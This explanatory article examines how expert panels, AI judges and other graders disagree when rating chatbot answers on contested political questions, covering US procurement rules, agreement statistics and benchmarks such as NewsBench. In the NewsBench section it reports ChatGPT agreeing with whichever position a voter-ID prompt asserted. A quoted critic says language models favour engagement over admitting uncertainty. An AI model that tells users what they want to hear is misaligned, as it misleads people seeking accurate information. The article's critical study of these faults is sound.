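# Partisan and disciplinary disagreement among expert panels that grade AI answers on contested questions

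## What is an expert panel asked to judge when it grades an AI answer?

An expert panel is a group of people with knowledge of a subject who grade an AI system's answers or set the standard by which others grade them. Companies, newsrooms and researchers use these panels for contested questions, meaning those on which informed people disagree about the facts, the forecast, the values or the fair way to frame the matter. The graders usually work from a rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale. Panels also differ in composition, meaning their members' politics, disciplines, professions and employers, so two well-qualified panels may give the same answer different grades.

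Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Do voter ID laws protect democracy?" These laws require voters to show identification before voting. In the United States, Republican politicians have generally pushed for them, and Democratic politicians have generally opposed the stricter ones. The chatbot replies that the laws protect elections by stopping people from voting under someone else's name, though critics say they make voting harder for some groups. A grader has to decide at least four things about this one-sentence answer.

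### Four judgments inside one grade

Graders judge whether the facts are right. An ID check can stop someone from voting in a neighbour's name, but how much protection that gives depends on how often people try it where nobody checks, and the reply omits this. That the laws make voting harder is also a claim of fact, and a grader would want to know for whom and by how much.

Graders separately judge how the reply handles uncertainty. The reply presents the protective effect as settled. If the research on fraud or turnout is thin, or if good studies reach different results, a fair answer would include that information. A grader can mark down the omission only if she knows what the studies found.

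A grader also has to decide whether the reply presents the best case for each side. This reply gives opponents only half a sentence and leaves out their stronger argument, that a citizen's right to vote should not depend on a document some eligible people lack, especially when the offence it is meant to prevent is so rare. It also leaves out some supporters' argument that public confidence in the result is worth protecting even where fraud is rare.

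Finally, the panel is asked to judge whether the answer takes a side. This answer presents the supporters' claim as fact but the objection as something "critics say". Many readers would call that slanted, while others would call it a direct answer to a direct question.

*How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, a Forum AI essay by Andy Hall, gives much the same list. Hall is a Stanford political economist who advises Forum AI, which builds expert panels of this kind. He wants a model to represent what is known, convey what is uncertain and present the strongest versions of competing interpretations, but to be decisive where the evidence points clearly one way. He also wants it to refuse both sides equally often and be equally up to date on both, though a grader cannot check either of these from a single answer. He reports a test in which ChatGPT, asked "Why did the US and Israel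 bomb Iran?", drew its entire answer from Al Jazeera's reporting, which a grader might object to even if every sentence were true.

### What can be checked and what rests on values

Accuracy is the easiest quality to check. A grader can look up what a state's law requires, or whether a cited study exists and found what the chatbot claims. But accurate answers can still differ in which facts they include. Two answers about voter ID laws may both be free of error even if one gives only the number of fraud convictions and the other gives only the number of citizens without ID.

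A grader can only partly check whether an answer describes uncertainty accurately. The grader can establish that published estimates conflict, but must judge how much conflict justifies the phrase "the evidence is mixed", and people tend to demand more of evidence they dislike. A grader can also check whether an answer includes a given opposing argument. It is harder to tell whether the answer presents that argument in its strongest form, and people who hold the view are probably best placed to judge.

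Judging whether an answer takes sides depends most on values, because it requires a baseline for what counts as neutral. Two people could agree on every number about voter ID laws and still disagree about whether the laws "protect democracy" if one thinks democracy depends chiefly on keeping ineligible votes out and the other thinks it depends chiefly on letting every eligible voter in. Each would see the other's preferred answer as slanted.

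The criteria can also conflict. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A grader who rewards even-handedness will reward false balance too, unless she has first decided that the question is open. People often disagree about whether a political question is open.

A rubric with only an overall grade hides what each panel member judged. One member may give an answer 2 out of 5 because a turnout figure is wrong, while another may give it the same grade because the tone offends her. Separate scores for each criterion at least show where the members disagree.

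### Why use a panel at all

User ratings are the cheapest alternative. But a supporter of voter ID laws tends to prefer an answer that favors those laws, so a thumbs-up measures agreement as well as quality. A developer who trains a model on such ratings is training it to please users. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, goes further, describing large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) as "designed to continue the engagement with users rather than acknowledge uncertainty".

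Developers grade their own models. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* grants that this is useful for catching faults quickly, but objects that the developer also decides how to test the system, which failures matter, what counts as acceptable and which results to disclose. Scores can drift upwards even if everyone acts in good faith. Hickok similarly complains that companies can train towards the industry's standard benchmarks while the same faults persist in real use.

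Large pools of paid raters avoid that conflict of interest but may lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Forum AI gives the example of a question about the Iranian nuclear negotiations, where the typical rater can tell whether an answer is coherent but not whether it gives the strongest version of each side's case. Automated tests, which compare an answer with a key, work well when the answer is a date or a name but badly when it has to weigh interpretations.

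Forum AI offers expert panels as the remedy, so it is an interested party too. Its argument is stronger for some criteria than for others. A specialist in election law will know the turnout studies better than a crowd rater, which helps her judge how an answer handles facts, uncertainty and opposing arguments. It is much less clear that her training gives her any authority on whether ballot access matters more than ballot security.

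### The US government as a customer

The US government has made some of these judgments a condition for selling LLMs to federal agencies. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23 as Executive Order 14319, allows agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual prompts truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

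The order's truth-seeking principle covers judgments about facts and uncertainty fairly well, and its neutrality principle covers whether an answer takes sides. Neither principle requires an answer to include the strongest opposing arguments. The order also takes a position on what counts as ideology by including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its account of DEI, although many social scientists treat these as subjects of research. A grader who follows the order closely might mark down an answer on voter ID for mentioning systemic racism, while a sociologist might mark down an answer that omits it.

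The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policy, issued instructions for implementing the order on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to require compliance in every new LLM contract and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

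As evidence, vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a document summarising the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought gives paired prompts as an example. A tester might ask a model for the case in favour of voter ID laws, then for the case against them, and compare the replies. Refusals and word counts are easy to compare, but someone still has to judge whether the two cases are equally well made. M-26-04 contains no rubric for that judgment and no passing score.

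M-26-04 does not require an outside grader for LLMs either. Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy has lobbied for stricter purchasing rules, points out that an OMB memorandum of April 2025, by contrast, called for independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI. Vought wrote M-26-04 to complement that memorandum, so an agency could read the two together. Hickok adds that her group and others had warned OMB that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, was neither objective nor neutral, and that the administration, which had the same two principles to go by, kept expanding its use.

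Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, supplies a clause under which an AI system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause is stricter than the president's order in one respect, because the order forbids developers to build in partisan judgments intentionally, while a vendor could breach the clause unintentionally. Read literally, the clause can also conflict with truth-seeking, because some viewpoints rest on factual errors and accurate answers disfavor them. Contractors run the tests themselves, including prompt pairs where feasible, on test suites that the government approves, and they must verify compliance again every year. If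 they fail and do not fix the fault, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, took the opposite approach. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the agency issued its clause on September 28, 2026, effective for new solicitations from October 19, while formal rulemaking continues separately. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency cut most references to "unbiased AI principles", along with earlier language against partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and their models must acknowledge uncertainty. But the government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content".

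Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the cuts reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what the remaining phrase, ideological content, meant. She said it "could mean very different things to different people".

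The Pentagon followed with a memorandum dated October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, wrote that it makes compliance mandatory and gives purchasing staff three templates that they may adapt to each contract. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported concern that officials could apply the memorandum's broad language unevenly.

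### Measuring how far graders agree

An evaluator can test McSherry's point about different people by having several people grade the same answers and counting how often their grades match. The result is called inter-rater agreement. Its simplest form is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two graders gave the same grade.

Say two graders each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 80, and they agree on 86.

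| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Grader A fails | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Eighty-six percent sounds high. But two people who each passed 80 answers at random, without reading any of them, would also agree most of the time. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance alone gives agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the graders filled:

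kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A common convention calls 0.56 "moderate", though the cut-offs are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on the pass rate. The same 86 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.72 if each grader had passed 50 answers, and 0.22 if each had passed 90. A kappa from a test that nearly every model passes is therefore hard to compare with one from a difficult test, and a raw agreement percentage is hard to interpret without the pass rate.

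Cohen's kappa is for two graders and fixed categories. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders, works when some grades are missing, and can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than a gap between 4 and 5. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 answers above, it also comes to about 0.56.

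These figures don't show what kind of disagreement produced them. The two graders differ on 14 answers, seven in each direction. Perhaps they were tired or misread a sentence, and would have graded those answers differently a week later. If so, the disagreement is random, and averaging more grades reduces it, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of grades. If one grade is typically off by a point, the average of 25 independent grades is typically off by a fifth of a point.

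Now suppose that the seven answers only A passed all lean towards voter ID laws and the seven only B passed all lean against them. The table and kappa are the same, but the disagreement is now systematic, meaning that it follows a stable difference between the graders. A thousand more grades from A and B would only measure that difference more precisely. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator has to have people grade the same answers twice, or sort the disagreements by the graders' politics or training and look for a pattern.

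Some graders are stricter than others, so they can disagree systematically without the disagreement being political or serious. In this example, three graders score five answers on a ten-point scale, with the answers ordered from most supportive of voter ID laws to most opposed.

| Answer | Grader C | Grader D | Grader E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliest to the laws | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Mildly friendly | 8 | 6 | 6 |
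| In the middle | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Mildly hostile | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Most hostile | 5 | 3 | 9 |

C and D have zero percent agreement because D scores every answer two points lower than C does. They still rank the answers in the same order, and adding two points to each of D's scores would remove the difference. C and E both average 7 and agree on the middle answer, but they rank the five answers in opposite orders, so adjusting for strictness can't reconcile their scores.

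The intraclass correlation (ICC) can separate these cases. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders or noise. Evaluators use two main versions. The consistency version ignores a constant gap between graders and gives C and D a perfect 1. The absolute-agreement version counts that gap as disagreement and gives them about 0.56. For C and E, the consistency version gives −1, the lowest possible value for two graders. Readers need to know which version was used to interpret a published ICC. When ranking chatbots, a strict grader does no harm as long as she grades all of them. When certifying that a chatbot scored at least 6, her strictness can decide the result. C would pass four of these five answers, and D would pass two.

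## Who grades AI answers on politics today, and do their verdicts agree?

Forum AI launched NewsBench, a benchmark of how chatbots handle news and politics, in May 2026. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that over several months the company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 answers, on subjects from elections and foreign affairs to healthcare and consumer questions. AI judges, which are language models that Forum AI tuned to reproduce human experts' grades, graded the answers for factual accuracy, neutrality and the quality of their sources.

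Newsrooms, researchers and the developers have graded many of the same chatbots using other methods. Their verdicts match NewsBench's on some points and contradict them on others.

### How NewsBench turns expert opinion into grades

Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the method. Staff first collect political questions from online sources. They then interview the experts at length about how they would evaluate an answer, for example how they would judge its sources or decide how much confidence the evidence allows. Staff use these interviews to write a rubric, which the experts then test on real chatbot answers.

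During the trial, staff look for vague criteria and for cases where experts apply the same criterion in good faith and reach different grades. They rewrite the rubric, measure inter-rater agreement and try again, until the experts agree that the results match what they would have concluded themselves. Engineers bring in the AI judges only after this. They calibrate the judges on the experts' grades and reasoning, and keep adjusting until the judges' grades closely match the experts'.

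Rewriting a rubric can resolve disagreements caused by vague criteria. When experts disagree about values, however, staff can raise agreement only by picking a side, dropping the criterion or wording it so loosely that everyone can accept it. Suppose the Republicans on a panel want an answer on voter ID to mention public confidence in elections, while the Democrats think this gives a weak argument too much credit. Both groups could accept a criterion that asks for "the relevant arguments on each side", but someone would still have to decide whether public confidence is relevant.

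Forum AI acknowledges that reasonable experts will sometimes disagree. It says its judges capture the "central tendency" of expert judgment, and that the hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel of experts and the company's leadership team. The company's leaders therefore have some influence over the most contested answers, but Forum AI does not say how often they use it or whether they can overrule the experts.

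When Forum AI launched, TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* listed experts including Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Larry Summers, a Treasury secretary under President Clinton. The list also included the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria, the historian Niall Ferguson, and the commentators Scott Jennings and Salena Zito. One early investor was the venture fund of Perplexity, whose chatbot competes with the four in NewsBench.

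The NewsBench post describes the people who set its standard only by type, such as former cabinet officials, economists and national security veterans. It does not list which of the named experts took part or how many came from each party. The post refers readers to a white paper for the full method, which Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* credits to Forum AI with experts from Stanford and the University of Washington.

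### What 86 percent agreement leaves open

Forum AI says it adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time. The launch post does not break this figure down by criterion, and some criteria are much easier to match than others. About 15 percent of answers cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. If the experts would have objected to the same share, a judge that never objected on those grounds would still agree with them about 85 percent of the time. Almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality. If the experts would have failed the same share, a judge that passed every answer would agree with them about 76 percent of the time.

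The post also doesn't explain how the experts reached a consensus. They might have voted, averaged their scores or talked until they agreed. If they voted, a unanimous verdict and a three-to-two verdict could count equally as consensus, and the 86 percent could hide a large difference between the two kinds of verdict.

Suppose five experts grade 1,000 answers. They are unanimous on 800 and split three to two on 200. An AI judge matches them on 780 of the unanimous answers and 80 of the split ones:

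| | Answers | Judge matches the majority | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts unanimous | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| Experts split 3–2 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

This judge does worse than chance on the answers that divide the experts. It would be good at catching wrong dates but poor at deciding whether an answer on voter ID takes sides. Another judge could also score 86 percent with its mistakes spread evenly across the answers experts agree on and those they don't, and the overall score would not distinguish the two judges.

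Readers also need to know how often one expert agrees with the rest. A judge that matches the consensus on 86 percent of answers represents the panel better than most of its members do if a typical member matches it on 80 percent, but falls well short if a typical member matches it on 97 percent. Forum AI measured agreement among its experts while it was writing the rubric, but neither of its two posts reports the result, overall or by party. The experts could have split along party lines on most election questions and still produced a consensus for the judges to match.

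The 86 percent may or may not come from answers the engineers held back while tuning the judges. Engineers who adjust a judge until it reaches a target on one set of answers should expect a lower score on a new set.

### What the judges found, and how the companies replied

The judges found at least one factual error in about 30 percent of the answers. ChatGPT did best, with errors in about 9 percent, followed by Gemini at 25 percent, Claude at 41 percent and Grok at 43 percent. Many errors were small, such as a stock price off by a few dollars, but others were serious. For example, Gemini put the 2026 rise in Arkansas health-insurance premiums at 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent. Statement reports that the error rate was 26 percent on questions that change little over time and 44 percent on breaking news.

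These findings are the least likely to depend on the graders' politics, because anyone can check a fact such as an insurance premium. Judgments of neutrality are more likely to. Among the answers that failed the neutrality check, ChatGPT's leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times as often and Gemini's 5 times as often. Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. The ratios show the direction of each chatbot's failures but not how often it failed.

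NewsBench included a pair of prompts on voter ID laws, one stating that they protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT's answers failed because they agreed with whichever statement the prompt made. Grok's failed because they took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini passed by engaging with each statement without endorsing it.

Some other neutrality failures could also be classified as factual ones. Asked why fewer women than men enter technology jobs, Grok speculated that differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" explain most of the gap, and Forum AI classified the answer as a neutrality failure. A grader would call the same answer inaccurate if they thought the research contradicted it, or overconfident if they thought the research was unsettled.

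The launch post claims that an answer about the midterm elections has a 90 percent chance of a material flaw, meaning a factual error, a clear bias towards one side or a citation of a news outlet controlled by a foreign state. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. Across all subjects, fewer than 25 percent of answers failed on neutrality and about 15 percent cited state media. Even if no answer had more than one of these flaws, the three shares would add up to only 76 percent.

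So either the election answers were much worse than the rest on neutrality or sources, or the 90 percent includes other sourcing faults. Over 45 percent of all answers, for instance, cited a commercial source such as a retailer or an investment bank. The total is also higher because an answer fails if it fails any one criterion. Each criterion Forum AI adds can raise the failure rate but not lower it, and an answer with one wrong date counts the same as one that openly favours a party.

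Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the only one of the four developers to comment to Bloomberg. Its spokesperson said that the company would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, and that it trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis. Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, repeated Forum AI's criticism that developers grade their own models. Bloomberg noted that Forum AI, too, had used its own AI model to grade the answers.

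Statement asked the chatbots to respond to the findings. Their replies don't represent the companies' views, but one of ChatGPT's contains the reasonable objection that NewsBench measures how closely an answer resembles professional newsroom work rather than how close it is to the truth. The two could differ on any subject where experienced journalists and officials share a mistaken view.

### Panels in which people do the grading

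Human panels have graded political answers too. In 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, had election officials and AI specialists rate chatbots' answers to voters' questions.

Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) used human experts on a much wider range of subjects in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. They tested the free versions of eight chatbots during 2025 on 30 topics in 15 countries, including caste in India, secularism in France and immigration in the United Kingdom. One group of experts wrote or verified a short reference text on each topic. A separate group, who could consult the reference text for context, scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. The overall score was the unweighted average of these four scores.

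Because the two groups were separate, no one graded answers against a text they had written. But the study reports averages without inter-rater agreement, so it does not show whether a second grader would have given the same scores. Every country average, such as 4.69, 4.38 or 3.75, is a multiple of 1/16 after rounding, as one would expect if each of the eight chatbots received a single whole-number score on each of two topics. If so, the averages include only one score per chatbot and topic, and nobody could calculate agreement between graders from those scores.

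This makes the differences between countries hard to interpret. The United Kingdom averaged 4.69 for neutrality and Argentina 3.75. The chatbots may well describe British politics more neutrally because they have more English-language material to draw on, which is roughly how Dragomir and colleagues explain the overall pattern. However, the graders were regional or subject specialists, and if different people graded the two countries, stricter grading of the Argentine answers would produce the same gap. Dragomir and colleagues say that another panel might score neutrality or balance differently on topics such as secularism, caste or West Papua.

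Comparisons between chatbots are safer, provided that the same graders scored all eight on a given topic. Grok had the highest overall average at 4.59, followed by Gemini at 4.35 and ChatGPT at 4.10. In NewsBench, however, Grok made the most factual errors. The two tests set different tasks, and they probably used different versions of Grok. A short, neutral prompt for a paragraph on the caste system gives a chatbot fewer chances to make mistakes than a question about this week's news.

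### A reporter, an answer key and AI judges without a panel

Most other recent tests have no expert panel. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which a single reporter marked whether each answer from six models contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post limited the models to 30 words and told them to write at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. It took its questions from an earlier study by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers, in which some 10,000 Americans judged the slant of chatbots' answers.

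In the Post's test, GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. As a check, the Post asked every question five more times and graded those answers with an AI model, which matched the reporter's grading in 98 percent of cases. This agreement suggests that the rubric is easy to apply, but not that it measures the right thing. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the Post's results, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

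*Artificial Ignorance*, published in the opinion outlet Issues & Insights in August 2026, used an answer key instead of graders. The research group Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood popular on the left or the right, and put them to paid versions of four chatbots. One question is whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student in the United States has risen since 2000. According to the key, it has risen by 31 percent. Just Facts attributes the opposite belief to Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, who had counted only state and local money.

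Two graders using the same answer key can't disagree about whether an answer is correct, but Just Facts still chose which falsehoods to test. The published percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers are consistent with a split of 67 questions aimed at left-wing falsehoods and 33 aimed at right-wing ones. On the smaller set, one wrong answer lowers a chatbot's score by three percentage points. A group with other politics could write 100 equally accurate questions and get a different pattern. Just Facts published its questions and wrote its analysis plan before it began, so critics can check its choices.

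Developers grade their own models with AI judges. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96 percent, Anthropic's own two models scored 95 and 94 percent, GPT-5 scored 89 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent.

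Anthropic did not give itself the top score, which is some evidence of good faith. But it ran Claude with its usual background instructions, which tell Claude to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any, which could have helped Claude. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that on October 14, 2026 Anthropic claimed a 99 percent even-handedness score for its three newest models. The site did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result on the Anthropic pages it checked.

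OpenAI also tests its own models and found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any earlier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Such a comparison can show a company's progress but not how its models compare with a rival's.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, run before the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a letter, in neutral, positive and negative wordings. Six models produced about 148,000 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal. Two human coders were assigned 540 texts to check, but this work was unfinished at publication, so nobody yet knows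 how often a human would agree with Gemini's labels.

The researchers then compared each model's average position with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The distance measure also codes each party's position on an issue as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never as 0. A model that wrote only neutral text would score 0 on every issue. Its distance from each party would then be the average strength of that party's positions, regardless of direction, so the party with the mildest positions would count as the closest.

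### The verdicts side by side

| Test and grader | ChatGPT or GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBench (Forum AI): AI judges tuned to experts. Answers with a factual error | 9% | 41% | 25% | 43% |
| NewsBench: direction of neutrality failures | 16:1 left | 13:1 left | 5:1 left | 4:1 right |
| 15 countries (Dragomir and colleagues): human experts. Overall score out of 5 | 4.10 | — | 4.35 | 4.59 |
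| Washington Post (Schaul): one reporter. Only left / only right / both | 80 / 3 / 17% | 43 / 0 / 57% | 7 / 0 / 93% | 40 / 33 / 27% |
| Just Facts (Issues & Insights): answer key. Correct on left-wing / right-wing falsehoods | 75 / 94% | 81 / 91% | 76 / 91% | 84 / 73% |
| Anthropic, 2025: Claude as judge. Even-handed pairs | 89% | 94–95% | 97% | 96% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Axios): its own test | Less bias than earlier models | — | — | — |
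| Sweden (Bruinsma and colleagues): Gemini as judge. Issues with mostly neutral texts, of 107 | 77 | 31 | 43 | 9 |

A dash means the source gives no score for that chatbot. The model behind each chatbot also changed between tests. For example, Anthropic tested GPT-5 in 2025, and the Post tested GPT-5.5 in 2026.

Grok stood to the right of the other chatbots in every 2026 test that measured political direction. Its neutrality failures in NewsBench mostly leaned right, it gave the Post far more right-only answers than any other model, and it was the only model that did worse on right-wing falsehoods than on left-wing ones. In Sweden, Grok's texts were much more favourable than the others' to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants. They also leaned against a third legal gender, while the other models' texts supported it on average.

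The three American tests also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini lean left when they lean at all. On the Just Facts questions, only ChatGPT's lean was statistically significant. A bipartisan network of experts, a newspaper reporter and a group that writes about left-wing falsehoods are unlikely to have the same biases, so their agreement on direction is fairly good evidence that the lean is real by American standards. The tests aren't fully independent, though, because Andy Hall, who advises Forum AI, also worked on the study that supplied the Post's questions.

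### Where the verdicts change

The graders agree much less on how large the lean is and on which chatbot is best. GPT gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test and the most neutral texts in the Swedish one. Answer length is an obvious possible reason. The Swedish researchers allowed about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, while the Post allowed only 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side on a question about the electoral college.

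*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this by repeating the Post's experiment and relaxing its conditions one at a time. The last row includes only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The author calls the excluded questions fringe.

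| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Same conditions, repeated | Similar | 38% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No writing instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No writing instructions, no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The author set out to criticise the Post, but one of the author's own AI judges matched the Post's published labels on 178 of 180 answers. The grading therefore stayed nearly constant while GPT-5.5's result fell from 80 percent to 16 percent. The labels cover 30 answers from each of six models, so one answer changes a model's score in the Post's test by more than three percentage points.

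Leaving out the fringe questions is a contestable choice. One of them asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, and Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. Under the Post's rubric, Gemini's answer is balanced and the others are left-leaning. But many Republicans would also reject conquest, and a panel worried about false balance might mark Gemini down. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* similarly objects that some of the positions coded as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

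The rubric can change the verdict even when the answers stay the same. The LessWrong author also had AI judges regrade the answers under a stricter standard, which counted any preference for left-leaning arguments and any failure to take right-leaning ones seriously. GPT-5.5 left out the right-leaning side in 16 percent of its answers but showed at least some leftward preference in 73 percent, and an evaluator could honestly report either figure as the share of biased answers. For Claude, the figures were 0 and 29.5 percent. The regrade percentages appear to be based on the 95 answers that remained after the fringe questions were removed.

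The same behaviour can also count as a virtue under one rubric and a fault under another. NewsBench failed ChatGPT for agreeing with both statements about voter ID laws. The prompts in Anthropic's test often ask outright for an argument on one side, and a model scores high for even-handedness if it argues each side equally well. The Swedish researchers asked for texts that called a proposal a good or a bad idea, and recorded one-sided replies as compliance.

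"Balanced" can refer to different calculations. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced" of the six chatbots. Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok did so in only 27 percent, but its one-sided answers nearly cancelled out, with 40 percent to the left and 33 percent to the right. Claude presented both sides twice as often as Grok, so a user who asks one question would probably get a more balanced answer from Claude, even though Grok's average over all the questions is closer to the middle.

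Bruinsma and colleagues note that an American study with a similar design found that all the models it tested were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Sweden, they found no clear preference for any party, and they suggest this is partly because Swedish politics as a whole sits further left on taxes and welfare. If so, a text that a Swedish panel considers centrist could look left-wing to an American one.

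Accuracy rankings also differ between graders. NewsBench found errors in 41 percent of Claude's answers and 9 percent of ChatGPT's. On the Just Facts questions, the percentages imply that Claude got about 84 of 100 right and ChatGPT about 81. A free-form answer can contain a dozen claims, any of which may be wrong, while a multiple-choice answer contains one. Just Facts also warns that its precise wording may have made the questions easier.

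The prompts, model versions, answer lengths and rubrics all differ, so the table can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the graders. Isolating their effect requires giving different graders the same answers and the same rubric. Anthropic did this on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but the models may also share habits from similar training, which would lead them to make the same mistakes.

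Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes what the two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed about. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Claude failed pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people held different views, without doing what the user had asked. It also failed pairs in which one side received a noticeably better argument than the other. GPT-5 passed some pairs of each kind.

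## Do fact-checkers and crowd raters split along party lines?

Fact-checkers were grading politicians' claims long before companies assembled expert panels to grade chatbots' answers. PolitiFact, for example, has published verdicts since 2007. Researchers can compare fact-checkers' archives to see how often two organisations reach the same verdict on the same claim. Other researchers have paid members of the public to rate similar material.

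Crowd raters split along party lines to some extent, most clearly when they choose what to rate. The evidence that fact-checkers' verdicts split this way is thin, partly because the main studies compare organisations rather than individuals whose politics are known.

### Choosing claims and grading them

A fact-checker chooses which claims to check, then gives each one a verdict. Bias in the choice can mislead readers even if every verdict is right. Suppose the politicians in each of two parties make 1,000 checkable claims, of which 100 are false. A fact-checker picks 60 false and 20 true claims from the first party, and 20 false and 60 true from the second. Her scorecard will show the first party making false claims 75 percent of the time and the second party 25 percent. A second fact-checker who checks the same 160 claims would agree with every verdict and not notice the bias.

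Fact-checkers can also disagree about verdicts without favouring a party, if one organisation is stricter than the other with everyone. The disagreement is partisan only if it depends on the speaker's party, for instance if one organisation is stricter than the other with Republicans and more lenient with Democrats. To find this pattern, a researcher needs claims from both parties that both organisations checked. Even then, the comparison wouldn't reveal a political lean that both organisations share, because they would agree with each other.

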